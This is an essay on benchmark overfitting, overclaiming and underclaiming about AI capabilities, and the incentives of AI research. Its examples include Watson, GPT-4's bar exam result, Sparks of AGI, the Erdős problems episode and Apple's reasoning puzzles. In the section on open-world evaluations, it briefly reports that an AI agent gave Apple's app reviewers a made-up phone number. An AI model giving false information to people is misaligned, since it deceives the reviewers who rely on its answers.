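ImageNet suggests that repeated testing doesn't always ruin a benchmark. For years, researchers tried new methods on the same 50,000 test photographs and kept whatever scored best. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) checked for damage by rebuilding the test with new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

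Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that did better on the old photographs led by even more on the new ones. If developers had been fitting their models to quirks of the old photographs, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder.

Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found much the same in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers more than 100 contests on the website Kaggle. Entrants can submit many times and see their score on one part of the test data, while the organisers keep another part for the final ranking. Entrants who chose submissions that scored well on the first part by luck should do worse on the second. The researchers found little sign of such a drop in most contests.

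The size of the test helps to explain these results. For a model that gets 80% of 50,000 photographs right, the standard deviation of the score is only about 0.18 percentage points:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50,000) ≈ 0.0018

The best of ten equally good models would therefore look about 0.3 points better than it is, and even the best of a million would look less than one point better. Since models tend to make mistakes on the same photographs, the real inflation should be smaller still. But on a small test of 500 questions, the best of ten equal models would look almost three points better than it is.

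This calculation assumes that researchers don't use earlier scores to design their next model, but they do. In theory, someone who studied the scores carefully enough could build a model that fits the test and is useless for anything else. In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed that a leaderboard can limit this danger by announcing a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. Researchers who ignore everything except a new record do something similar, so the field's focus on records may have protected its benchmarks a little.

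In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt argues that benchmarks are useful mainly for ranking models, and that models can keep their ranking on other data even when their scores change. The evidence from ImageNet supports him. It is also strong evidence that a field can make real progress while its researchers chase records. But it doesn't show that rankings are reliable when researchers choose among different benchmarks and report only the ones they won.

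The reassurance applies only partly to language models trained on the open web. The models that competed on ImageNet mostly learned from the same training photographs, and the test photographs were kept separate. Developers of language models choose their own training text, which may include the test questions. They can also train on similar questions, which isn't cheating but can still change the ranking. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training examples from none to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

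LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and that an AI model judges the answers, so the result may not apply to human voters. That's a fair defence of Chatbot Arena, but many other benchmarks also use fixed questions, and a developer who prepares for one of them could outrank a rival whose model is better. Hardt and his colleagues have suggested giving every model the same practice on a task before comparing them, so that a developer gains less from having prepared. Fresh questions, like those Arena's users type every day, protect against memorised answers, but a developer can still prepare for the kinds of questions people tend to ask.

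## From one result to a claim about AI in general

People can draw misleading conclusions from an accurate score. Suppose a language model scores 80% on a medical exam. A careful author will write that this model, used in this way, scored 80% on this exam. A less careful author might write that the model can diagnose patients, which treats the exam as if it were the job. A newspaper might then report that AI can diagnose patients, which extends the claim from one model to all of AI. If the model had scored 30%, the same two errors would have produced the headline "AI can't diagnose patients", which is also an overclaim.

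### Watson, from a quiz show to cancer care

In February 2011 IBM's computer Watson played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against two of its most successful champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Watson won $77,147 over two games, compared with $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. For each clue it generated many possible answers, searched its stored texts for evidence about each one, and estimated how likely each was to be right. It pressed the buzzer only if its highest estimate was high enough.

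This was an impressive result on a very clear test. The test also suited a machine, since Watson received the clues as electronic text and could press the buzzer very quickly. Most importantly, a *Jeopardy!* clue has one short answer that somebody has already written down. A cancer patient's records are full of gaps and abbreviations, there is no answer key, and doctors may have to wait years to find out whether a treatment was the right one.

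IBM announced the day after Watson's last Jeopardy! broadcast that it would bring the system into medicine. In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas started using Watson to build an adviser for its doctors. It spent about $62 million and put the project on hold in 2016. The university's auditors criticised the contracts and the spending but did not assess whether the system worked. The hospital had also changed its electronic records system, and nobody had connected the adviser to the new one. The project's failure is therefore weaker evidence about Watson's medical ability than people often assume.

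Evidence about another product, Watson for Oncology, is more direct but mixed. In 2018 the medical news site STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations, and reported that doctors had trained the product largely on hypothetical patients. A study that year of 638 breast cancer cases at an Indian hospital found that the product's recommendations agreed with a specialist panel's 93% of the time. The study didn't measure whether patients did better, or how often a second panel would have agreed with the first, which would have been a useful baseline. IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022.

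Winning a quiz and keeping patients alive are both fairly precise goals, but the ability that supposedly connected them, which IBM described as understanding natural language, was loosely defined. Watson for Oncology relied heavily on the judgement of doctors at one New York hospital, so it was quite different from the quiz machine, but sharing its name helped give it the same reputation. Under Drew McDermott's renaming test, the product would have had a plain name such as "Treatment Ranker 1.0", and a hospital offered it would probably have asked to see a clinical trial.

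### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, which American law graduates have to pass before they can practise, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The score was 298 out of 400, comfortably above the pass mark. Branford and Kraft point to a Forbes story from the same day as an example of how journalists spread benchmark scores. According to Forbes, GPT-4 beat 90% of lawyers trying to pass the bar. (People who are trying to pass the bar aren't usually lawyers yet.)

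Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, published a re-analysis in 2024. He traced the top-10% figure to an approximate conversion based on the exams that Illinois holds in February. Many of the people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they tend to score lower than other candidates. Martínez estimated how GPT-4 would have ranked in other groups:

| Group | GPT-4's percentile overall | GPT-4's percentile on the essays |
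|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates in February | About 90th | Not estimated |
| Illinois candidates in July | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row, and only the comparison group changes. Martínez also questioned the score itself. He reproduced the multiple-choice part, but the researchers who marked the essays had not followed the exam board's guidelines.

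Using the wrong comparison group is a mistake about baselines, and people can make it even when the goal is precise, as in a typing contest. Vagueness becomes a problem when people treat the bar exam as a test of being a good lawyer. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected at the time that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. As with chess, a person's good score is better evidence than a machine's of other abilities, such as noticing that a client is leaving something out.

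But GPT-4 had probably still passed the bar exam. OpenAI put its predecessor in about the bottom 10%, so the improvement was large even if both percentiles were too generous. Concluding from Martínez's correction that GPT-4 was no good at law would also have been a mistake.

### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

Eight days after GPT-4's launch, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about an early version of the model. They thought it could reasonably be viewed as an early but incomplete AGI, by which they meant a system at the human level, according to The Decoder. They took their idea of intelligence from a group of psychologists who in 1994 had called it "a very general mental capability". It involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas, learning quickly and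 learning from experience (quoted in Fanatical Futurist, 2023).

The paper did have a definition, but by its own account GPT-4 didn't fully meet it. The researchers found that the model was weak at planning and admitted that it arguably couldn't learn from experience, because it didn't keep updating itself as people used it. The definition doesn't say how much of each ability is enough or how to test for it, so nobody could use it to settle whether GPT-4 was an early AGI. The word "sparks" made the claim even harder to refute, because it sets no minimum for how much general intelligence the model must show.

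The researchers mostly invented tasks and judged the answers themselves instead of relying on standard benchmarks. For example, they asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn by writing code in a language meant for technical diagrams. To check that it could identify the parts of the drawing, they removed the horn from the code and asked the model to put it back, which it did in the right place. They also tested it on programming problems that had appeared after its training data ended. These were sensible controls, but most of the examples had nothing comparable.

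Outsiders couldn't repeat the work exactly, because Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 that it never released to the public. The paper had no fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule, so readers couldn't work out how often the model would fail on tasks like the ones it had passed. That failure rate matters a lot when researchers choose which examples to print. Ece Kamar, one of the Microsoft researchers, conceded that the behaviours were "not always consistent", according to WinBuzzer (2023). Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University suggested the paper could be seen as a public relations pitch disguised as research.

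Some critics objected to the inference more than to the method. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites François Chollet's argument that benchmarks measure skill, and that enough training data can give a model skill without giving it any general ability to reason. Chollet made this argument in 2019, well before GPT-4, but it applies to any claim that a model is intelligent because it does many things well. Columbia Engineering quotes Noah Smith of the University of Washington, who thinks even the phrase "machine intelligence" applies a notion about humans to machines too easily.

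The Microsoft team could reasonably say that they were exploring. A fixed benchmark can easily miss abilities that nobody expected a new model to have. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) defend studying a few long, messy tasks closely, even though such studies are hard to repeat. In their first study, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. The agent needed avoidable help once, when it lost track of where it had stored some credentials, and it gave Apple's reviewers a made-up phone number. The experiment cost about $1,000.

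Like *Sparks*, that study was not a benchmark, but its conclusion was much narrower. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers specify what they are trying to measure, record every human intervention and release the logs. They also warn that one success shows what an agent can do under favourable conditions, but is little evidence of how reliably it will do it again. The Microsoft team's paper would have been less disputed if they had drawn a similar conclusion from their unicorn.

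### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that records which are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the ten problems. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site meant he personally didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Bubeck, who had moved from Microsoft to OpenAI and had also publicised the results, clarified that the solutions were already in the literature. Days earlier, he had accurately described a similar result as GPT-5 discovering that a problem on the list had been solved some twenty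 years before.

Finding those papers was useful, since Bloom had missed them despite being an expert. A proof may be decades old, in another language, or in an article about something else. But "found a solution" can mean either finding a proof in the literature or proving the theorem, and these are different abilities.

This claim lasted about a weekend, while people are still arguing about *Sparks*. Both came from companies with a lot to gain from them, and Bubeck was involved in both. The obvious difference is that "previously unsolved" has a clear test. If an old paper contains a proof, the problem was already solved, and people can check that without agreeing on a theory of intelligence. The precise wording did not prevent the exaggeration, but it allowed people to correct it quickly and conclusively.

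The correction was also weak evidence about what AI would be able to do next. AI has since proved major open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so it was wrong to conclude from the Erdős episode that language models could only look up other people's mathematics.

### When failures become claims about AI

Bowman (2021) argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers who study language models had become so wary of hype that they often made the opposite mistake, which he called underclaiming. He gave several examples of how a sound negative result can turn into an unsound claim.

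The simplest way to turn one result into a claim about AI in general is to ignore which model failed. In Jia and Liang's 2017 experiment with misleading sentences, the best system that Bowman lists scored 81 on the ordinary SQuAD questions and 39 on the harder of two misleading versions. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 and 69, with about half as many errors on the misleading version. But a 2020 paper still cited the 2017 experiment as evidence about "current deep learning systems". XLNet still scored 20 points lower on the misleading version than on the ordinary questions, so misleading sentences remained a problem, though a much smaller one than the citation suggested.

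Delays in research make this mistake easy. Bowman randomly sampled ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have analysed in much the same way, got 96% right. A reader who compared the latest successes with the latest criticism would have been comparing different generations of models without knowing it.

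Researchers can also build failure into the test. Some benchmarks include only questions that a particular model got wrong. That model will score zero on them, and similar models will do badly, however good they are at everything else, so the scores are a poor measure of general ability. Bowman found papers that cited such scores as evidence that language models in general ignore negation or understand nothing.

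Bowman's example about "meaning" is the most relevant to loose terms. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. Bowman thinks the argument is sound if meaning is the relation between language and something outside language. But by that definition, a program trained only on text could translate perfectly, using a detailed internal model of the world, and still have no access to meaning. The argument therefore can't be used to predict how well a program will translate. Other researchers nevertheless cited it as if it had shown that language models do badly at understanding tasks. One paper used it to motivate a new training technique, although the model would still be learning from text alone and so, if the argument is right, still couldn't learn meaning.

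Bowman worried, in part, that researchers who understate what AI can do would lose credibility. For example, if they tell a company that its hiring software doesn't understand language, but the company can see that it reads applications perfectly well, the company may ignore them when they correctly warn that the software is biased. He also thought that a field that underestimates its current systems will prepare badly for the next ones.

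He proposed that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a model like it. He deliberately proposed no matching rule for successes. Researchers usually check whether a new model can still do what the old one did, but they seldom check whether it still fails where the old one failed, so reports of failure go out of date without anyone noticing.

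### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which seemed to show the limits of reasoning models, language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. They gave several of these models four kinds of puzzle that can be made gradually harder, hoping to avoid problems the models had seen in training and to see exactly where each model went wrong. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and on medium ones the reasoning models were ahead. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, both scored close to zero.

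The reasoning models also wrote out less reasoning as they approached that point, although they had plenty of room to write more. The researchers suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Later in the paper, they acknowledged that the puzzles were a narrow slice of reasoning tasks. The Guardian and the Wall Street Journal covered the paper, and some critics of AI took it as definitive evidence that the models couldn't reason.

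One of the puzzles, River Crossing, had a serious fault. Several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The Apple team had included such cases and counted them as failures, although checking that a puzzle can be solved is one of the most basic controls.

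Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from a later version. They replied that their conclusion still held, because the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. That is a good reply for the models they tested. But in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) found that a different reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved the small puzzles easily. The failure with three pairs was therefore evidence about certain models, not about reasoning models in general.

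Gemini also solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The solution takes 197 crossings but hardly any reasoning, because one pair can stay on board and ferry the others across, one pair at a time. Puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three were much harder for the model. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning it needs, whether the model succeeds or fails.

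The other disputed puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least:

2ⁿ − 1 moves

A single illegal move counted as complete failure, so even a very small error rate could have produced a collapse. The table shows what would happen to a model that gets each move right 99% of the time, with independent errors.

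| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of getting every move right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

The same arithmetic can make an ability seem to appear suddenly in larger models, though here it makes one seem to vanish. It isn't the whole explanation, because with a constant error rate the first mistake should come at about the same point however many disks there are. But Shojaee and colleagues found that one model typically got through about 100 moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve. Another model still collapsed at eight disks when they removed the randomness from its choice of words.

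Lawsen suggested that the models had learned the method but cut their answers short because of the length. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But he estimated that models had room for about twelve disks, and most collapsed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the first illegal move usually came early in the answer, which we wouldn't expect if the models were only cutting their answers short. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then removed the length problem by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time. Its success rate still fell as they added disks, with clear difficulty from about eight. Small errors could still add up over the 255 moves that eight disks require, so this doesn't show that the model misunderstood the puzzle.

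Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right. He ran too few trials for a firm conclusion, and the program is a textbook exercise that the models had probably seen. But if they did understand it, they were like a person who can write a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi but slips up when listing hundreds of moves by hand. Most people would say that person understands the puzzle. The models may therefore have passed if reasoning means knowing a method that works, but they failed if it means carrying out the method without mistakes. The Apple team didn't test people on the same puzzles, so we don't know how many people would also have failed.

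Most of the dispute was about questions that experiments could answer, such as whether a puzzle had a solution, and those were answered within months. Whether the models "really" reason is still an open question, and more experiments with disks probably won't settle it.

### How far the literature lags behind

The examples so far could be unusual, since people remember the most embarrassing ones. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) looked for the pattern in 18,574 papers that tested language models on tasks in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the most capable one available when the researchers ran the test, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about 8 points behind Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later.

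They also estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts stated conclusions about AI or language models in general, rather than the models tested. They describe an invented but typical case in which researchers test GPT-4o mini without reasoning or tools and write that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads this can't tell that the paper tested a small, cheap model. Even a doctor who looked up the paper might not find out how the researchers had used the model. Among papers whose models had an optional reasoning mode, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether it was on.

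The figure of 10.45 points depends heavily on assumed test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers with usable full text gave the date of their tests, so for most papers Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raised the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowered it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may be unusually careful, so we can't assume the same gap for the others. The typical paper clearly used a model that was behind the best ones, but we don't know by how much.

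The estimate for abstracts is firmer. A language model classified all of them, and two people classified a sample of 231 so that the researchers could correct for the model's mistakes. The estimate would have been 50.2% with one person's judgements and 58.6% with the other's, so about half the abstracts generalised either way. The odds of generalising also rose by about 23% with each year of publication, though this figure is not corrected for the model's mistakes.

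None of this shows that the papers' conclusions are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the experiments with better models, which would surely still have failed in some of the same ways. Testing an older or cheaper model can also be the right choice, for example if it is the one a hospital uses. The researchers had also planned to compare the models in each paper with the best affordable model, but they didn't have the historical prices.

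The audit also tested whether papers reporting failure tend to use worse models, as many enthusiasts suspect. On average, the models in negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the best available than those in positive papers, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away, so the test did not reject the null hypothesis of no difference. Classifying papers as positive or negative was one of the less reliable parts of the audit, so the test may have missed a small difference, but it showed no sign that sceptics were picking weak models.

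As a remedy, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its three core items are the exact version of the model, the kind of capability the paper makes a claim about, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these would add about two sentences to most papers. The checklist resembles Bowman's rule, except that it applies to successes as well as failures. It would make it harder for researchers to write "AI" when their evidence is about GPT-4o mini, though it can't fix a bad experiment.

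### Why loose terms exaggerate in both directions

Claims that AI "can" or "can't" do something are ambiguous. "AI can do this" may mean that one system did it once, or that good systems do it nearly every time. "AI can't do this" may mean that one model failed once, that no existing system could succeed however people used it, or that no system ever will. Readers tend to assume the strong meaning, even though authors tend to have evidence only for the weak one.

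Benchmarks can also overstate or understate what AI can do. Kapoor and colleagues point out that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train for, so a model may do well on the test without getting much better at the work. An agent that could do the work may also score badly because a CAPTCHA blocked it from a website.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues blame the vagueness of AGI mainly for claims that are too favourable, but the same kind of vagueness has also helped sceptics overclaim. Microsoft's researchers inferred "sparks" of general intelligence from a collection of clever answers, and Apple's inferred possible barriers to general reasoning from four puzzles. In both cases, a loose term let researchers treat a small set of tasks as a test of a very broad ability. We don't know whether favourable or sceptical exaggeration is more common. Gringras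 and Salahshoor compared the models in positive and negative papers but not how often each group generalises, though their data could probably show that too.

If loose terms enlarge a claim in whichever direction its author already leans, enthusiasm for AGI can't be the whole problem. Most of the papers in *Frontier Lag* were about particular tasks, such as answering medical questions, that researchers can score without any theory of intelligence. The researchers still generalised their results to "AI", a term vague enough to make that easy. If everybody stopped talking about AGI, enthusiasts and sceptics could still exaggerate by using "reasoning", "understanding" and "AI".

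## What journals and conferences reward

A field can fill up with weak results even if all its researchers are honest. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, compare the process to the evolution of giraffes' necks. Giraffes that happened to have longer necks reached more food and had more young, so long necks spread. Similarly, if careers depend on publishing a lot, the methods that produce the most papers will spread, because the people who use them get jobs and train students. The argument applies whatever the researchers are trying to discover, so it's a serious alternative to the theory that loose goals make AI science worse.

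### A hundred imaginary laboratories

Smaldino and McElreath simulated a field with 100 labs, in which one new idea in ten is true. Each lab has a certain power, W, which is its chance of recognising a true idea when it tests one. Each lab also puts a certain effort, e, into rigorous methods, on a scale from 1 to 100. Effort takes time, so a careful lab starts fewer studies. Its chance of starting one in any given step of the simulation is:

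h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

Effort also determines how often the lab mistakes a false idea for a true one:

false positive rate = W ÷ (1 + (1 − W) × e)

A lab could achieve perfect power by accepting every idea it tested, but it would then accept all the false ones too. (If W is 1, the formula gives a false positive rate of 1.) Effort allows a lab to recognise most true ideas and still reject most false ones. The labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives the conventional false positive rate of 5%:

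0.8 ÷ (1 + 0.2 × 75) = 0.05

Journals in this imaginary field publish every positive result about a new idea and no negative ones. If power stays at 0.8, the formulas imply the following output for one lab over 100 steps:

| Effort | Ideas tested | False positive rate | True findings published | False findings published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5% | 5 | 3 |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 6 | 14 |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 8 | 60 |

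The most careless lab publishes 68 papers in the time the careful one takes to publish 8. It tests more ideas, and a much larger share of its tests come out positive.

At the end of each step, the program picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten at random again and copies the one that has earned the most credit from its publications to create a new lab. The new lab inherits its parent's methods, occasionally with a small random change, much as a student picks up a supervisor's habits. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation 50 times, for a million steps each, and averaged the results.

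When they held power constant and let effort vary, effort collapsed and most published findings became false. When they held effort constant and let power vary, the labs eventually declared every idea true. They admit that no real lab could get away with that, but they think the first result is more realistic because an institution can check some aspects of power, such as whether a study had enough participants, while reviewers find it very hard to spot false positives.

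### What replication changed

Letting labs repeat one another's studies did not stop effort from collapsing in Smaldino and McElreath's model, even on terms very favourable to replication. Journals published every replication, and each earned half as much credit as a new finding. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had earned from that finding. Replications rose from 1% of all studies to only about 8%. When the researchers fixed the share at 25% or even 50%, effort fell more slowly but eventually reached its minimum.

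To find out why, they compared careful and careless labs without letting the methods evolve. With enough replication, careful labs did better on average. But a few careless labs escaped detection by luck, and these had the highest scores. Since the program copies the best of ten labs, those few had far more influence on the next generation than the average lab did.

This result depends on how strongly the field favours its most successful labs. If universities hired people from any lab with a respectable record, replication might protect careful methods much better. Smaldino and McElreath think real science is closer to their model, because a few elite universities train most new professors.

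Smaldino and McElreath also looked for evidence outside their simulation. In 44 reviews of social and behavioural research published between 1960 and 2011, the average power to detect a small effect was only 0.24, and it had not improved, although statisticians had been complaining about it since 1962. Their model would predict this, but it would also happen if researchers misunderstood statistics, and Smaldino and McElreath don't regard the evidence as conclusive. The evidence also can't separate the effects of career pressure from those of loose goals, because psychologists study many loosely defined things.

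In the model, effort doesn't raise power, so the careless lab publishes more true findings than the careful one (eight against five), but they are hard to find among 60 false ones. If somebody could easily sort the true findings from the false ones, science might be better off with the careless lab. The harm done by low effort therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to check a result.

### Where AI research differs from the model

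Checking a result often takes little work in AI. A psychologist who doubts a finding has to recruit new volunteers, but an AI researcher who doubts a score can sometimes download the code and the test and run them again the same day. ARC Prize could analyze the Hierarchical Reasoning Model closely because it had the model's code. Other researchers also want methods they can use, so they soon drop any that don't work. In the simulation, a lab gets only a tenth of a paper's credit when another lab confirms its finding, which is surely too little for a field where people constantly build on one another's programs.

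The model fits AI better in other ways. University researchers need publications, and frequent mentions of the "state of the art" in abstracts suggest that conferences favour papers that report improvements. Methods may spread even faster than in the simulation, because anyone who copies another group's code can also copy its weak baselines.

Repeating an AI experiment is often cheap, but few people can afford to repeat the training of a leading model, and companies often keep the details secret. More importantly, repeating an experiment usually checks only the score. If the test questions were in the model's training data, the score will be just as high the second time. Likewise, repeating Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment on Llama-2 would produce the same map without adding the controls it lacked.

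In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) changed another of the model's assumptions by letting labs spend time on theory, which helped them choose ideas that were more likely to be true before testing them. Careful methods could then survive even without replication. Critics of loose goals could argue from this that a field that can't agree on what reasoning is may have less theory to guide its choice of experiments. But researchers can have a good theory of why a training method lowers a program's error rate without any theory of intelligence.

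### What successful papers have in common

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane and colleagues (2022) examined what researchers present as the merits of their work. They read line by line 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, published in 2008–2009 and 2018–2019. Of the 59 values they identified, the most common were performance, generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15% of the papers explained how the project met a need in society, and 1% discussed its potential for harm.

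Some of these values are good for science, such as the emphasis on quantitative evidence, which encourages better experiments. None of the six requires a grand goal, although "generalisation", which usually means doing well on new data, is easy to confuse with general intelligence. The study also has no comparison group of rarely cited papers. If those papers stressed performance just as often, the emphasis is a custom of the field and doesn't explain why some papers succeed.

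The field has also concentrated on a small number of tests. In *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled* (2021), Bernard Koch and colleagues traced which datasets machine-learning papers used between 2015 and 2020. Researchers working on a given task increasingly used the same few datasets, many of which other people had built for a different task. According to an AIhub interview about the study, about 12 of some 400 institutions created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all use.

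A researcher who picks a familiar dataset can compare her method with dozens of others, and reviewers will know what counts as a good score. But if the dataset represents the problem poorly, everyone who uses it will make the same mistake. Critics tend to overlook that when reviewers expect results on a particular dataset, authors have less freedom to search for one that makes their method look good.

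### How scores replaced slower judgement

*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, by Koch and the sociologist David Peterson, traces how this came about. It is the latest version of a paper they first posted in 2024, and it draws on interviews, archives and computational analyses covering 1956 to 2021. They argue that most sciences rely on "organic" evaluation, in which researchers review, cite and argue about one another's work until they gradually agree on what is good. Researchers can value a theory for being simple, for example, or for explaining something puzzling. Organic evaluation was weak in early AI, and benchmarking gave the field a "formal" system instead, which defines progress as a higher accuracy score.

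Koch and Peterson think benchmarking and deep learning (the use of large neural networks with many layers) then strengthened each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large networks were unusually accurate. But nobody could easily explain how these networks worked, so it was harder to judge them by anything except their scores. The field became what they call a "monoculture" devoted to making models bigger. They think this brought "breakneck progress" but discouraged researchers from exploring methods with other strengths, such as being easier to explain.

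This account is plausible, and it fits how DARPA used shared tests to revive speech research. But we can't rerun the history of AI without benchmarks to test it. In the 2024 version, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson themselves say that AI's success challenges the belief that science needs open-ended exploration to progress.

### The case for judging by scores

Reviewers are not very consistent. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 10% of submissions to two separate committees (Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2023, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*). The committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of these papers. Since the conference rejects most submissions, this means about half the accepted papers would have been different if the organisers had repeated the review.

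A score can be much fairer than that, because a student nobody has heard of can beat a famous lab on a public test without reviewers having to like her theory or recognise her university. In the 2024 version of their paper, Koch and Peterson say that benchmarks gave researchers clear signals of progress and let the field absorb new talent quickly. Hardt accepts many of the ethical objections to benchmarks and agrees that they give large technology companies an advantage, but he writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that their success in driving progress is undeniable. His institute's page, *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes them as the only mechanism that moderates a field in which researchers otherwise follow no apparent rules. If that's right, weak work would face even fewer obstacles without benchmarks.

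But scores can put new ideas at a disadvantage. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that a new method has to compete almost immediately with established ones that have been tuned for years. For example, researchers had tried translating with neural networks by 1997, but older statistical methods scored higher on benchmarks until computers and training methods improved. The early networks did translate worse, so their low scores were correct, but those scores were a poor guide to which approach would be better in twenty years.

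Reviewers can sometimes recognize value in a paper that its performance scores don't reflect. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images by trying to fool a second network, did not claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. Lotfi and colleagues use this example to show the limits of scores, but it also shows that a paper could be accepted without outperforming existing methods. They concede that nobody can observe the good ideas that disappeared, so we don't know how much has been lost.

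They also warn that reviewers short of time rely too much on things they can check easily, such as benchmark scores. If every reviewer does this, adding a fourth won't help much, because she will probably make the same mistake as the other three. They suggest accepting some papers mainly for their scores and others mainly for their novelty, and choosing partly at random between papers of similar quality.

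Scores are a better way than reviewers' opinions to find out which program does best on a test, but reviewers still have to judge whether the test is a good one.

### Abstracts that promise more than the paper

A busy reviewer may judge a paper by its abstract. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a system to measure whether a paper's claims go beyond its evidence. They used eight language models to extract 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers from two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. The models then searched each paper for supporting evidence and scored each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). They scored the claims again using the paper's peer reviews as well.

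In one demonstration, the researchers reworded a claim from a paper about how language models represent sentences in several ways. A version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments but no proof. A version beginning "Our observations suggest" made a more modest claim from the same evidence and scored 0.1. An author could therefore fix some overclaims in a few minutes without running another experiment.

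Two human judges each rated only 30 of the more than 10,000 claims, and their agreement with the models was fairly good (0.62, where 1 would be perfect). The researchers used only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score, so these may not be typical. Giving the models the reviews raised their scores by just 0.028 on average. Perhaps the models had already detected most of the problems, or reviewers seldom complain about exaggeration.

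*RIGOURATE* shows that a program can detect overstatement with moderate accuracy. It is much weaker evidence that conferences reward overstatement. Showing that would require finding that papers with overstated abstracts are accepted more often than equally good papers with modest ones.

### More papers than anyone can check

Reviewers have less and less time for each paper. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*. But reviewing was apparently quite arbitrary even when the conference was much smaller, since the 2021 experiment found about the same inconsistency as a similar one in 2014. These two experiments can't show how reviewing has changed since 2021.

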